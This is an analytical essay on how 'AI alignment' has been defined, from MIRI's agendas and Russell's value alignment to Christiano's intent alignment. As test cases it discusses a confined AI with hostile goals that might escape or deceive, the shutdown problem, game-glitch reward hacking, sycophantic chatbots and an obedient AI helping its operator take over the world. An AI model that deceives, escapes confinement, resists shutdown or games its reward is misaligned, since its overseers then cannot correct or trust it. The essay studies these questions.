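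One of the agenda's eight topics was therefore how to measure a machine's impact. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed choosing a few important features of the world and predicting them twice, once assuming the machine carries out its plan and once assuming it follows a default "null" policy. The further apart the predictions are, the larger the penalty. But this also penalizes effects that people want. A machine that builds someone a house could reduce its penalty by keeping the owner out, because living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy.

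Mild optimization was another topic. A machine whose goal is to make 1,000 paperclips may use every resource it can reach to make sure it has made 1,000. Its makers could tell it to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success, but the first such plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Jessica Taylor had suggested a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions. Its makers need a range of actions that is safe to draw from at random and whose top 1% will probably do the job.

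Both ideas suit machines with limited jobs. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* contrasts a machine that carries out its users' short-term goals with what Bostrom called a "sovereign", a self-directed machine that plans for the long term. It notes that MIRI had become more interested in the first kind. Such a machine can ask its users about anything ambiguous before and during a task, and the task eventually ends. In a talk at Google, Soares (2017) accordingly described the problem as aligning smarter-than-human AI "with operators' goals", and his first example was the task of filling a cauldron. MIRI published the talk under a title that kept the broader aim, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

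### Two strawberries

MIRI later adopted a stranger standard example of a limited task, in which an AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry this exactly takes very advanced abilities, so a weak machine cannot pass just by being harmless. If the machine makes strawberries rather than something else, its operators can evidently direct it, and if it then stops, they can probably also limit what it does.

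Bensinger explained that MIRI chose this goal because it wanted a challenge that sounded almost comically simple and unphilosophical but still captured the main obstacles. Under coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older hope, a machine would work out what humankind would want on reflection and then act on it. People can check whether two strawberries match without knowing what humankind would want.

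In Bensinger's account, MIRI narrowed its aim because capabilities were advancing too quickly for anyone to settle the details of extrapolated volition in time. The methods that were succeeding were also much harder to analyse and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. MIRI therefore came to think that the first advanced AI should do only the minimum needed to stop other AIs from destroying the world soon afterwards, and that the rest of the original goal could wait. The strawberries represent that minimum. This account comes from the same recollection that did not quite match Soares's, but its general direction is believable because the 2016 agenda also covered limited tasks.

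One critic of the example argued that even an aligned AI might fail the test, because it would care that 1.8 people die every second and would not stand by once the strawberries were finished. Another found the phrase "nothing else" unclear. A defender replied that the AI only has to avoid steering the large-scale state of the world, and that its operators could put everything it needs in one room. This reply answers the second objection but not the first. If the first critic is right, the task measures how well people can direct a machine, and a machine that had fully adopted human values might do worse on it than one that had not.

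Another objection was that a machine able to reliably end a dangerous period by carrying out a few difficult jobs might give its owners a weapon for imposing their will on everyone else. Bensinger answered that he usually had in mind uses without force, such as speeding up the emulation of human brains on computers. He added that he no longer thought AI-enabled interventions of this kind were the best way forward.

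### Whether "aligned" meant preventing extinction

hollerith's claim about the first people to speak of "alignment" was that they mainly wanted to prevent human extinction or something similarly terrible. That is a claim about motive. It is easy to slide from it to the stronger claim that preventing extinction is what the word meant. The early documents allow a check, because they define the word, specify which machines it applies to and give reasons for working on the problem early.

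In March 2015, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) briefly summarized the 2014 agenda for readers of the Future of Life Institute's website and repeated the three challenges.

| Document | What alignment requires | Systems covered | Catastrophe and extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014 | The system "reliably pursues beneficial goals" | Smarter-than-human systems | A system that is not aligned "could cause catastrophic damage"; no mention of extinction |
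| Soares, March 2015 | The system is "reliably aligned with human interests" | Smarter-than-human systems | No mention of either |
| Yudkowsky, page created in March 2015, wording from January 2017 | Running the system "produces good outcomes in the real world" | "Sufficiently advanced" systems | No mention of either |

Preventing an existential catastrophe was clearly a large part of the motive for the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing and gut feeling are not enough given the prospect of "catastrophic damage", and they wanted correctable designs so that human errors "do not lead to catastrophe". They also argued that a superintelligence would by default take resources from people. Human extinction is a natural conclusion from that argument. They did not spell this out, but Yudkowsky had done so in 2004.

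The definition requires a machine's goals to be beneficial, which is a much higher standard than human survival, and it does not mention extinction. A superintelligence that wiped out humanity would certainly be misaligned, but so would the machine that kidnaps people for cancer research, even if humanity survived and got its cure. MIRI may have avoided the word "extinction" to sound less alarming to academics, but that would not explain why the definition requires beneficial goals.

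Later work on extinction treated survival as an extra condition. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites both MIRI agendas for the general meaning of alignment, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system behaves well according to the values of another entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity. It calls an AI "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. Only for its own purposes, the paper counts a prepotent AI as misaligned if humanity could not survive it, and it allows that other work might set the threshold elsewhere. This stipulation would have been unnecessary if "misaligned" had already meant "likely to cause extinction".

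*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also separates misalignment from its possible consequences. It calls an AI's goals misaligned if they conflict with human interests, and describes the irreversible loss of human control over the world as something misaligned systems might cause.

The common story is therefore right that extinction worried MIRI, but it is wrong if it treats preventing extinction as the original meaning of "alignment". MIRI's early definitions covered only systems that were smarter than people or otherwise very advanced, whereas Russell had included fairly unintelligent systems from the start. The strawberry task is closer to preventing extinction than the 2014 definition is, because MIRI intended the task as a model of the minimum that would keep the world from being destroyed.

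### Whether the definition is too broad

Christiano thought the Arbital definition was very bad, and had assumed it was just loose talk. He objected that many people believe their work helps AI have good results, so nearly all of them could say they work on alignment. Research in AI ethics would count if it improves the outcome of future AI. So would work on distributing the benefits of AI, for anyone who thinks distribution matters to the value of the future, and even research that only makes AI more capable, if greater capability makes a good outcome more likely. He added that people who use such a broad definition cannot complain when "alignment" drifts to mean anything at all.

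Bensinger argues for a broad definition because a narrow one can lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. MIRI wanted people to look for any technical method that gets good results from powerful AI. Limiting a machine's abilities or confining it might help, although neither improves its goals. If the field defined alignment as giving machines good goals, researchers might neglect a useful method because it did not fit the definition, or perfect the goals and then discover that something else mattered more.

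Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of a definition. Bensinger wanted to specify what would count as success, so it made sense to include every route to it. Christiano needed to separate one kind of research from another, and a description of success cannot do that if almost everyone hopes to contribute to it. His example of capability research is particularly strong because Yudkowsky himself had refused to separate building an advanced AI from getting good outcomes from it.

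In practice, MIRI chose its work by criteria other than the definition. Its 2014 agenda was limited to problems that were approachable, little studied, unsafe to leave to machines, and more useful for designing aligned systems than intelligent systems in general. Soares and Fallenstein knew that some readers thought the agenda sounded like generic AI theory. They admitted that progress on it could make intelligent systems easier to design, but argued that it would help much more with aligned ones. People can reasonably disagree with that judgement about the effects of research. Christiano's solution was to define alignment by what an AI is trying to do, which is intent alignment.

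### The three test cases

The confined machine, which has hostile goals but does useful work, is not aligned by the 2014 definition because it does not pursue beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein wanted machines with no incentive to escape or deceive anyone, although they thought research on containment might also be worthwhile. By Yudkowsky's Arbital definition, the machine's makers have succeeded if it stays confined, since running it has good results. He would not have advised anyone to try this, and the same page recommends treating human monitoring as unreliable and fragile. The machine's behaviour also serves its operators' interests, as the 2016 agenda requires, but Taylor and colleagues rejected long-term solutions that depend on a system's inability to think of a particular strategy.

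The definitions differ most clearly on the obedient machine, which helps its operator take over the world. It does not pursue beneficial goals or produce good outcomes on any ordinary view of "good", but it serves the operator's interests. Taylor and colleagues added that advanced systems should not pose "risks to society at large", which this machine plainly does, but that condition is not in the phrase that defines their question. One advantage of the narrower usage, according to Bensinger, is that it makes clear that people could use a well-aligned machine to do bad things.

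The polite chatbot is neither aligned nor misaligned by the 2014 and Arbital definitions, because it is not smarter than people or advanced enough. The 2016 agenda comes closer to including it, since it concerns learning systems as they become more capable and uses present-day examples, such as a program that exploits glitches in a video game to get a high score. Even so, Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory if it works on modern systems but would predictably fail on highly capable ones, so a method that keeps a chatbot polite would also have to work on a much more capable machine.

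## Value alignment and the question of whose values

In Stuart Russell's usage, value alignment is a match between the objective a machine pursues and what people value. In a November 2014 comment, which FHI reprinted in part, he called the objective a utility function and warned that it might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". His definition is narrower than Yudkowsky's outcome alignment. A machine with exactly the right objective could still do harm through ignorance or bad luck, so it could meet Russell's definition without meeting Yudkowsky's.

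In his 2015 essay for Edge, Russell explained how researchers had come to overlook the problem. They had studied how a machine can maximize whatever score someone sets for it, and how it can gather the information this requires, but they took the score itself as given, as economists and statisticians usually do. If the machine did something stupid, they could say that its decisions were excellent and the score was wrong. Russell pointed out that nobody would accept this excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

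### What an objective leaves out

Russell argued in 2014 that a machine that is good at maximizing its objective will often push any variables the objective leaves out to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

For example, suppose a robot has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, s, and care, c, and its owners value the product, s × c. If they tell it to maximize speed, it chooses s = 10 and c = 0, which is worth 0 to them, whereas an even split would have been worth 25. The robot doesn't need to dislike care to do this, because the objective counts only speed and any effort put into care reduces speed.

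A less capable robot would do less damage. If it started from an even split and could move only one unit of effort, it would end at s = 6 and c = 4, which is worth 24. Its owners might never notice their mistake. Russell wrote in 2015 that researchers did not yet understand how much more harm small errors in alignment might do as decision-making improves.

The argument depends on a tradeoff between the variables. If the robot could be careful without slowing down, it would have no reason to be less careful. But Russell, like Soares and Fallenstein, expected any sufficiently capable machine to seek resources for its task, so it could still compete with people for many things its objective leaves out.

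### Household robots and the end of the species

In the 2015 essay, Russell gave two reasons to study value alignment. The first is that misaligned machines more capable than humans might cause "species-ending problems". The second, which he called "much more immediate", is that domestic robots and self-driving cars will need to share many human values. Russell (2017) repeated the second point in slides for a January 2017 conference, writing that even "subintelligent systems" need value alignment and that there are strong economic incentives to provide it.

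Russell saw the careless household robot and the machine that turns the universe into paper clips as two cases of the same fault. The two machines differ in how much power they have, which is not part of his definition. This is further evidence that "alignment" did not originally mean preventing extinction.

### Learning what people want

If people cannot write down everything they value, a machine might learn it by watching them. Russell's first suggestion was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method starts with someone's behaviour, assumes it is roughly the best way to earn some reward, and infers that reward. In Russell's example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable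 in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns to value tea.

It is hard to infer people's values from their behaviour, partly because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A person who walks past a café may dislike coffee, be late or have no money. People also don't reliably do what is best by their own standards. In a set of slides, Russell described humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". In 2015 he hoped that a cautious machine with very open assumptions about human values would talk with people at length before doing anything serious.

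*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) turned this hope into a formal definition of value alignment. The paper describes two flaws in the simpler method, in which a robot watches a person and copies their reward function. First, the robot would want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the human's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that a robot learns less from watching its owner make coffee efficiently than from an owner who explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and lets the robot try.

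"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. A quantity, θ, represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value of θ. In each round, both players see the state of the world and act, then receive the same reward, which is calculated using θ. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

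In their example, the two players make office supplies. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It starts by assuming that all values of θ are equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot expecting this behaviour would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The inference is slightly wrong, but the human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

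Making one of each gives a total reward of 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples gives 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.55. A person who ignores the robot makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, so the best behaviour for teaching the robot differs from the best behaviour when acting alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed to teach visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. But a program played the part of an ideal human teacher, so the result does not show how well real people would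 teach. The method for finding the best pair of strategies also assumes that someone can program both the human and the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

In his slides, Russell applies the same idea to the off switch, the subject of MIRI's shutdown problem. A robot that is uncertain about the human's objective can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is about to do something the human would regret, so it has a reason to allow the shutdown. This works only while the robot remains uncertain and the human is a fairly good judge of when to intervene.

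### "Provably beneficial" and "control"

Russell later moved from "value alignment" to "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control", as davidad noted. In his 2017 slides, Russell hoped to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it, assuming the robot solves some formally defined problem arbitrarily well. The term "beneficial" replaces a comparison of two sets of aims with a comparison of a person's situation with and without the machine. Russell changed his terms gradually, since the same slides still use "value alignment".

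Russell also changed his mind about the word "values". In his earlier slides, the robot's only objective is to realize human "values". His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the principle from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with "preferences" instead. In *Human-Compatible AI*, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels quotes the book's explanation for the change. People kept asking Russell whose values he planned to install, because in ordinary speech values are what we use to resolve moral dilemmas. He had meant the technical sense, in which value measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise".

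A machine that satisfies preferences needs some rule for choosing between the preferences of different people. A 2017 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, reported that AI researchers usually explained "value-aligned" as aligned with the user's values, even though Russell had written of the values of the human race. The post gives the example of an assistant that collects its user's medicine. The user wants the medicine quickly, but other people have a right to their place in the queue. One reader replied that nearly everyone cares about others, so even a single person's preferences would rule out most bad behaviour. This is a reasonable answer in the queue example, but it is weaker for the misanthropic user whom the post also discusses.

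### What "values" could mean

The philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separates these meanings most carefully. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI could align with. For example, a student might tell an AI assistant to get him a top mark in tomorrow's exam.

| Aligned with | What the assistant might do | Gabriel's objection |
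|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Change the mark in the university's records | Literal obedience gives people what they asked for, as with King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | Help him revise all night | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Offer the videos he always watches instead of revising | People choose things that harm them or others, and may want little because they have always had little |
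| Informed preferences | Send him to bed, because he would choose sleep if he knew how it affects memory | A rational and informed person can still have bad aims |
| Interests | Look after his health and career, perhaps with a leaked exam paper | Something can be in a person's interest without his having a right to it |
| Values | Refuse to help him cheat, even if he would never be caught | People disagree about which morality to use and who should choose it |

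Gabriel favoured the last option, partly because moral principles can include the others. For example, a principle might let people direct an AI as they wish unless this would harm someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his account of values is too vague to apply. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are merely a means to something else. Researchers can then learn what people value by asking about actual choices, which is an improvement, but the answers don't show whether people are right to value those things.

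Gabriel also divided alignment into a technical part, how to put values into a machine, and a normative part, which values to put in. He doubted that the two were separate enough to finish the technical part first and leave the philosophy for later, because a machine trained to maximize a total reward fits some moral theories better than others. It fits utilitarianism well, since utilitarianism also maximizes a total, the sum of happiness. A right that nobody may violate, whatever the benefit, is harder to express as a reward.

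Gabriel called a conception of alignment "minimalist" if it ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, and "maximalist" if it seeks the best values for a whole society or the world. The minimalist conception is enough for someone who mainly wants to prevent an existential catastrophe. Under the maximalist conception, an AI could be entirely safe and still be badly aligned.

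### One operator or everyone

Most of Gabriel's six options can be applied to one person at a time, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research had tended to apply them this way. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

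In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed, this is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of the effect and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and this is a failure of social alignment. The software could be identical in both cases. Learning Mark's wishes more accurately would help only with the first failure, and Korinek and Balwit argue that addressing the second requires social norms and laws.

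Social alignment can allow for some harm. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system might be worth having even if it displaces some jobs, provided that society would accept the balance of harms and benefits. This makes alignment partly a political judgement. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) goes further and argues that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

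LaCroix describes three sources of misalignment: a badly chosen objective, missing information about what the system is doing, and conflict among the people whose interests count. Predictive policing involves all three. Developers use past arrests as a stand-in for crime, the bias in the arrest records is hard to see, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct the system. The 2016 game has one human with one θ, so it deals with only the first two sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a group of humans with competing aims only as an interesting extension.

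### When people's values conflict

Aligning AI with everyone's values runs into the same disagreements as coherent extrapolated volition, and combining people's views can fail even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose three people rank three policies. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of combining individual rankings violates at least one of a few mild, reasonable conditions.

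According to Gardels, Russell replied that nobody he knows of in the field expects to find a single set of human values. A machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences and maximize total satisfaction across all people. A decision that affected only one country would then reflect the preferences of people there. When preferences conflict, somebody has to make a trade-off, whether an AI, the United Nations or a company.

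Adding up people's preferences avoids Arrow's result, which concerns rankings, because a total also counts how strongly people feel. But it is difficult to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and deciding to add them up is a moral choice. Russell also said that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious reason for killing him "every time". A simple total cannot guarantee that, since enough people with a strong enough wish could outweigh one life.

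Korinek and Balwit reply that an AI doesn't need a complete ranking. If people agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about B and C, a socially aligned system must choose A when it can. If only B and C are available, it can choose either and still be socially aligned. This sensibly rules out the worst actions, such as needless killing, but it offers no guidance on the questions people argue about most. Korinek and Balwit also expect agreement to shrink as the group gets larger.

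Gabriel's reply is to look for a fair way of choosing principles instead of the true morality, because imposing even a true morality on people who reasonably reject it would be a form of domination. He considered three ways to do this:

- AI could follow principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support.
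- People could ask what rules they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. They would probably want safe AI under human control, and might insist that it give the greatest benefit to those who are worst off.
- People could vote on principles and debate them, instead of having a machine continuously add up their preferences.

Under a strict version of the second approach, AI would not be "value-aligned" until it benefited the world's poorest people. This requirement follows from taking the word "values" seriously, and it is very different from preventing extinction.

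### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers now use "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to accommodate such disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes three usual forms. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. An "Overton" chatbot covers the range of views, a "steerable" one can answer from a particular point of view on request, and a "distributional" one gives each view in proportion to its support in some population.

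Vishwarupe and colleagues think that even a good mixture of views is not enough if a chatbot abandons its position whenever a user objects. They want it to acknowledge the limits of its perspective, point out conflicts of values, and change its answer for good reasons rather than under pressure. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with 198 and 100 cases, both models tended to follow the user's opinion and scored poorly on principled revision.

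Culture makes the problem harder because people can share a value and draw opposite conclusions from it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a factory that pollutes a region. One person defends it because its jobs help the community, and another opposes it because its pollution harms the community. Correctly learning that both care about the community would not be enough for a machine to determine what to do. Tzeng and Dignum add that values change over time, so a system aligned today may become misaligned without changing.

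*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that AI should not accommodate every set of values, because some produce failed states and extreme inequality, and that averaging people's preferences is therefore the wrong target. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for disagreement above it. This would prevent an AI from lying to please a majority. But laws differ between countries and some are unjust, so requiring lawfulness brings back part of the disagreement that the minimum was meant to settle.

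### The three test cases

The confined machine is misaligned in Russell's sense because its objective is still hostile, even though it is locked up and does useful work. For the same reason, it lacks both direct and social alignment, which Korinek and Balwit define by the goals a system pursues.

A machine that obeys an operator who wants to rule the world is badly misaligned by the standard of Russell's essays, which compare a machine's objective with the values of the human race. In the 2016 game, however, the only human is the operator and θ is whatever he wants, so a machine that helps him take over could be playing perfectly. Such a machine has direct alignment but lacks social alignment. It follows the operator's instructions and intentions, but fails by almost any moral standard that Gabriel considers.

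Value alignment covers the polite chatbot, because Russell included weak systems from the start. But the chatbot's polite answers are only indirect evidence of its objective, which might be to win users' approval. Its refusal to explain how to make a bomb frustrates a user who wants one but protects the people the bomb could hurt. The refusal is a failure of direct alignment if the user counts as the operator, but not if the operator is the company that runs the chatbot, since the company wants it to refuse.

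## Intent alignment

In April 2018, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a definition of alignment based entirely on what an AI is trying to do. Call the AI A and its operator H. In Christiano's definition, A is aligned if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem is then the problem of building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. Paul Christiano later called this kind of alignment "intent alignment". "Intent" refers to the AI's intent, though people sometimes think it refers to the operator's.

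Intent alignment differs from outcome alignment because an AI can meet this definition and still fail at everything it attempts. It also differs from value alignment because A can try to do what H wants without having H's values, or even knowing what they are.

### Motive, knowledge and skill

Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what his employer wants. He counted such an assistant as aligned even if the assistant misunderstood an instruction, overlooked a side effect, or foresaw the side effect without realizing that his employer would mind. He also counted an AI assistant as aligned if it tried to build another aligned AI and produced an unaligned one by mistake. Teaching these assistants more about the employer would make them better assistants but not more aligned.

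Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to get what H wants. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to oranges, so the claim is false because A isn't trying to get those. On the *de dicto* reading, the claim is true because A is trying to get whatever H wants, despite being wrong about what that is. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned by his definition.

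Once H complains, an assistant that aims to do what H wants will switch to oranges, while one that aims only for H to have apples will keep buying apples.

An aligned AI also has a reason to ask H what H wants. Christiano thought it would decide whether to ask by weighing how important the choice is to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It could get this decision wrong too and still be aligned. For example, it might fail to ask because it didn't understand when it was acceptable to interrupt.

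Rohin Shah later noted that this resembles the game in which a robot has to learn what a human wants. In both cases, a machine trying to help has a reason to collect information about the human. Shah hoped that intent alignment could produce the same good behaviour without the game's assumption that the human has one fixed reward function.

### What Christiano had meant by "control" and "alignment"

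Christiano had originally described this problem as part of "the AI control problem", following Bostrom. He had used "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of building AI systems that share human values, including clarifying what those values are. When he changed his terms, he moved the word "alignment" from a problem about values to a problem about motives.

Christiano also saw a slight difference between his new term and Bostrom's "control problem", which is how to cope with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to that problem and aims to prevent the difference from arising. Putting an AI in "a really secure box" is another approach, but Christiano didn't count it as alignment because the AI would still have bad motives.

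### "Trying" and "what H wants"

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise" and identified two weak points in it. He expected that only further research would show which precise concept it corresponds to.

The first is "trying". Christiano thought it was a mistake to assume that a machine is trying to achieve whatever objective its makers used to train it. Natural selection optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not generally try to maximize it. Similarly, a trained machine might be trying to do something that isn't part of its training objective.

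Christiano thought "what H wants" was even more problematic, and he considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem. This seems to conflict with his statement that "understanding what humans want" is a separate problem. The two claims are compatible if the makers of an AI have to settle what it means to want something, while the AI has to find out what its operator wants.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the definition could be made useful. She asked about a machine that infers people's values from their behaviour using bad assumptions about how people behave, and so arrives at an entirely wrong reward function. It might be trying to do what the user wants but be mistaken, or it might be pursuing something else. Shah answered that the machine, as she described it, was not intent-aligned, though he admitted the boundary was fuzzy. One possible test is whether the machine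 would change course if the user corrected it, as the assistant with the apples would. But this machine would interpret the correction using the same bad assumptions, so the test would not always give a clear answer.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, raised a different hard case. In it, a program perfectly imitates a well-meaning human and can consult an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the oracle to pursue something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation meant no harm. Dai replied that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. Christiano thought the combined system was not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions.

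That answer makes alignment depend on the situation as well as on the machine. Alignment also depends on what counts as one system. An assistant that accidentally builds an unaligned AI remains aligned, but if the two are counted as a single system, that system is not aligned.

### The argument for a narrow definition

Christiano accepted that a broader definition would be defensible. He preferred his own because he thought the problems it left out were much less urgent and probably needed completely different methods.

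Shah developed this into a division between motivation and competence. Researchers first work out how to build an AI that tries to do what people want, and then how to make it good enough to succeed. An AI with the right motives could still make mistakes, but Shah thought these were much less likely to cause human extinction. He contrasted this approach with a plan to define the behaviour people want and then build a machine that optimizes for it. Under that plan, researchers have to get both parts right to be safe.

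Dai liked the division but disagreed about which problems were urgent. He thought an AI with good motives might still damage people's values. It could give them power faster than their moral judgment could develop, or invent things far more addictive than video games. It might also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments while trying to help. Under Christiano's definition, all of these are failures of competence. Dai worried that researchers who adopted the definition would also come to think such failures matter less.

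Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realize that it should help people understand their values and do nothing drastic and irreversible in the meantime. Dai agreed that realizing this is easy but thought that helping was much harder. He also pointed out that an AI can't tell which actions are drastic without knowing a good deal about what people value. Reversing an action means undoing the harm it did, and what counts as harm depends on somebody's values.

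Christiano then wrote that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have included the sentence about urgency. He no longer claimed it was obvious that alignment deserved more attention than the problems Dai had raised. But he still wanted a separate name for the problem of motive, so that people could discuss it, work on it and compare its importance with that of other problems.

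This reduced argument is better because it does not require anyone to agree about priorities. Christiano's later views also suggest that he shared some of Dai's concern. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he discussed dangers from AI that he did not count as alignment failures. The one that scared him most was that AI might change how people talk to one another and decide what they want, and lead them to become people they would not have wanted to be. Nobody would be outside the process to notice the mistake, and the people who had changed for the worse would be happy with how they had turned out.

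### Which meaning came first

Dai and Christiano also disagreed about the term's history, first in 2018 and again in 2023. Dai argued that MIRI had used "alignment" in a broad sense before Christiano narrowed it, and that the older meaning should have priority. MIRI's earlier term, "Friendliness", had included working out what people really value, and Dai thought MIRI had adopted "alignment" as an exact synonym. He also worried that if somebody called alignment the most urgent problem, listeners might not know which problem they meant.

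His best evidence was the broad definition on Yudkowsky's Arbital page, which dated from January 2017 at the latest. He also found a document in which Christiano himself had written that "AI alignment" meant building systems that "robustly advance human interests". Vladimir Slepnev linked to that document in a 2017 post, which described alignment as giving future machines humanity's goals but listed research on social, economic and political issues as part of the subject.

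Christiano answered that early usage was often narrow. He considered MIRI's 2014 definition "basically the same" as his own, and thought Yudkowsky's 2016 talk was entirely about giving machines the right goals. He also cited the 2017 email in which Bensinger had suggested the word to him as a name for the principal-agent problem between developers and their AI. Christiano reasoned that this problem seems to be solved if the AI is trying to do what the developers want.

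The documents support Dai's main point about the chronology. A broad definition existed in writing at least 15 months before Christiano published his narrow one, and Christiano himself had earlier used a fairly broad one.

They do not show that the word was consistently broad before 2018, and Christiano was right about that. But he overstated how close MIRI's 2014 definition was to his own. He argued that doing what the user wants is one example of a beneficial goal. That holds for most users but not for one who wants to rule the world, so a machine can satisfy Christiano's definition and fail MIRI's.

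MIRI's 2016 agenda focuses on a system's operators, much as Christiano does, but it concerns the system's behaviour rather than its motives. Taylor and colleagues divided the agenda's work into "value specification" and "error tolerance". Error tolerance means avoiding harm even when the machine's objective is somewhat wrong, which goes beyond giving it the right motive.

Bensinger's email is weaker support than it first appears. Christiano later thought he had misunderstood it, and said the definition discussed in the thread was wider than his because it included confinement. When the subject came up again in April 2018, the compromise was that alignment meant either getting an AI to try to do the right thing or coping with the problems caused by its trying to do the wrong thing. Christiano did not think the difference mattered much in practice, because he knew of no work outside his definition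 that MIRI cared strongly about.

Dai and Christiano also argued about how people should use the word now. Dai suggested keeping "AI alignment" for the broad subject and calling Christiano's narrower problem "AI motivation". Christiano objected that nearly every existing use of "alignment" would then have to change, since most of them referred to the narrow problem. He also thought that "alignment" naturally suggests pointing a machine in the right direction, and that the broad subject already had a name, "beneficial AI". He eventually began to write "intent alignment" for the narrow problem. Dai later said he seemed to have lost the argument for the broad meaning, which he had hoped would remind AI companies that they owed people more than obedient machines.

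### Trying and achieving, intentions and true goals

Participants in a later forum discussion noticed that two questions were mixed together. One is whether an AI only tries to do something or achieves it. The other is whether that something is what a person wants the AI to do or what would serve the person's true goals. These goals can conflict with what the person asks for, as when a smoker who would like to quit sends an AI out for cigarettes.

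| | What the person wants the AI to do | The person's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI tries** | It sets out to buy cigarettes | It sets out to help the smoker quit |
| **The AI achieves** | The smoker gets the cigarettes | The smoker quits |

The participant who drew up the four combinations thought Christiano's definition was the top left and "outcome alignment" the bottom right. That left the top right without a name, although it is what many people hope for from an AI. Another participant used "outcome alignment" for the bottom left. In his view, the right-hand column was a special case of the left, in which the person wants the AI to work out and pursue their true goals.

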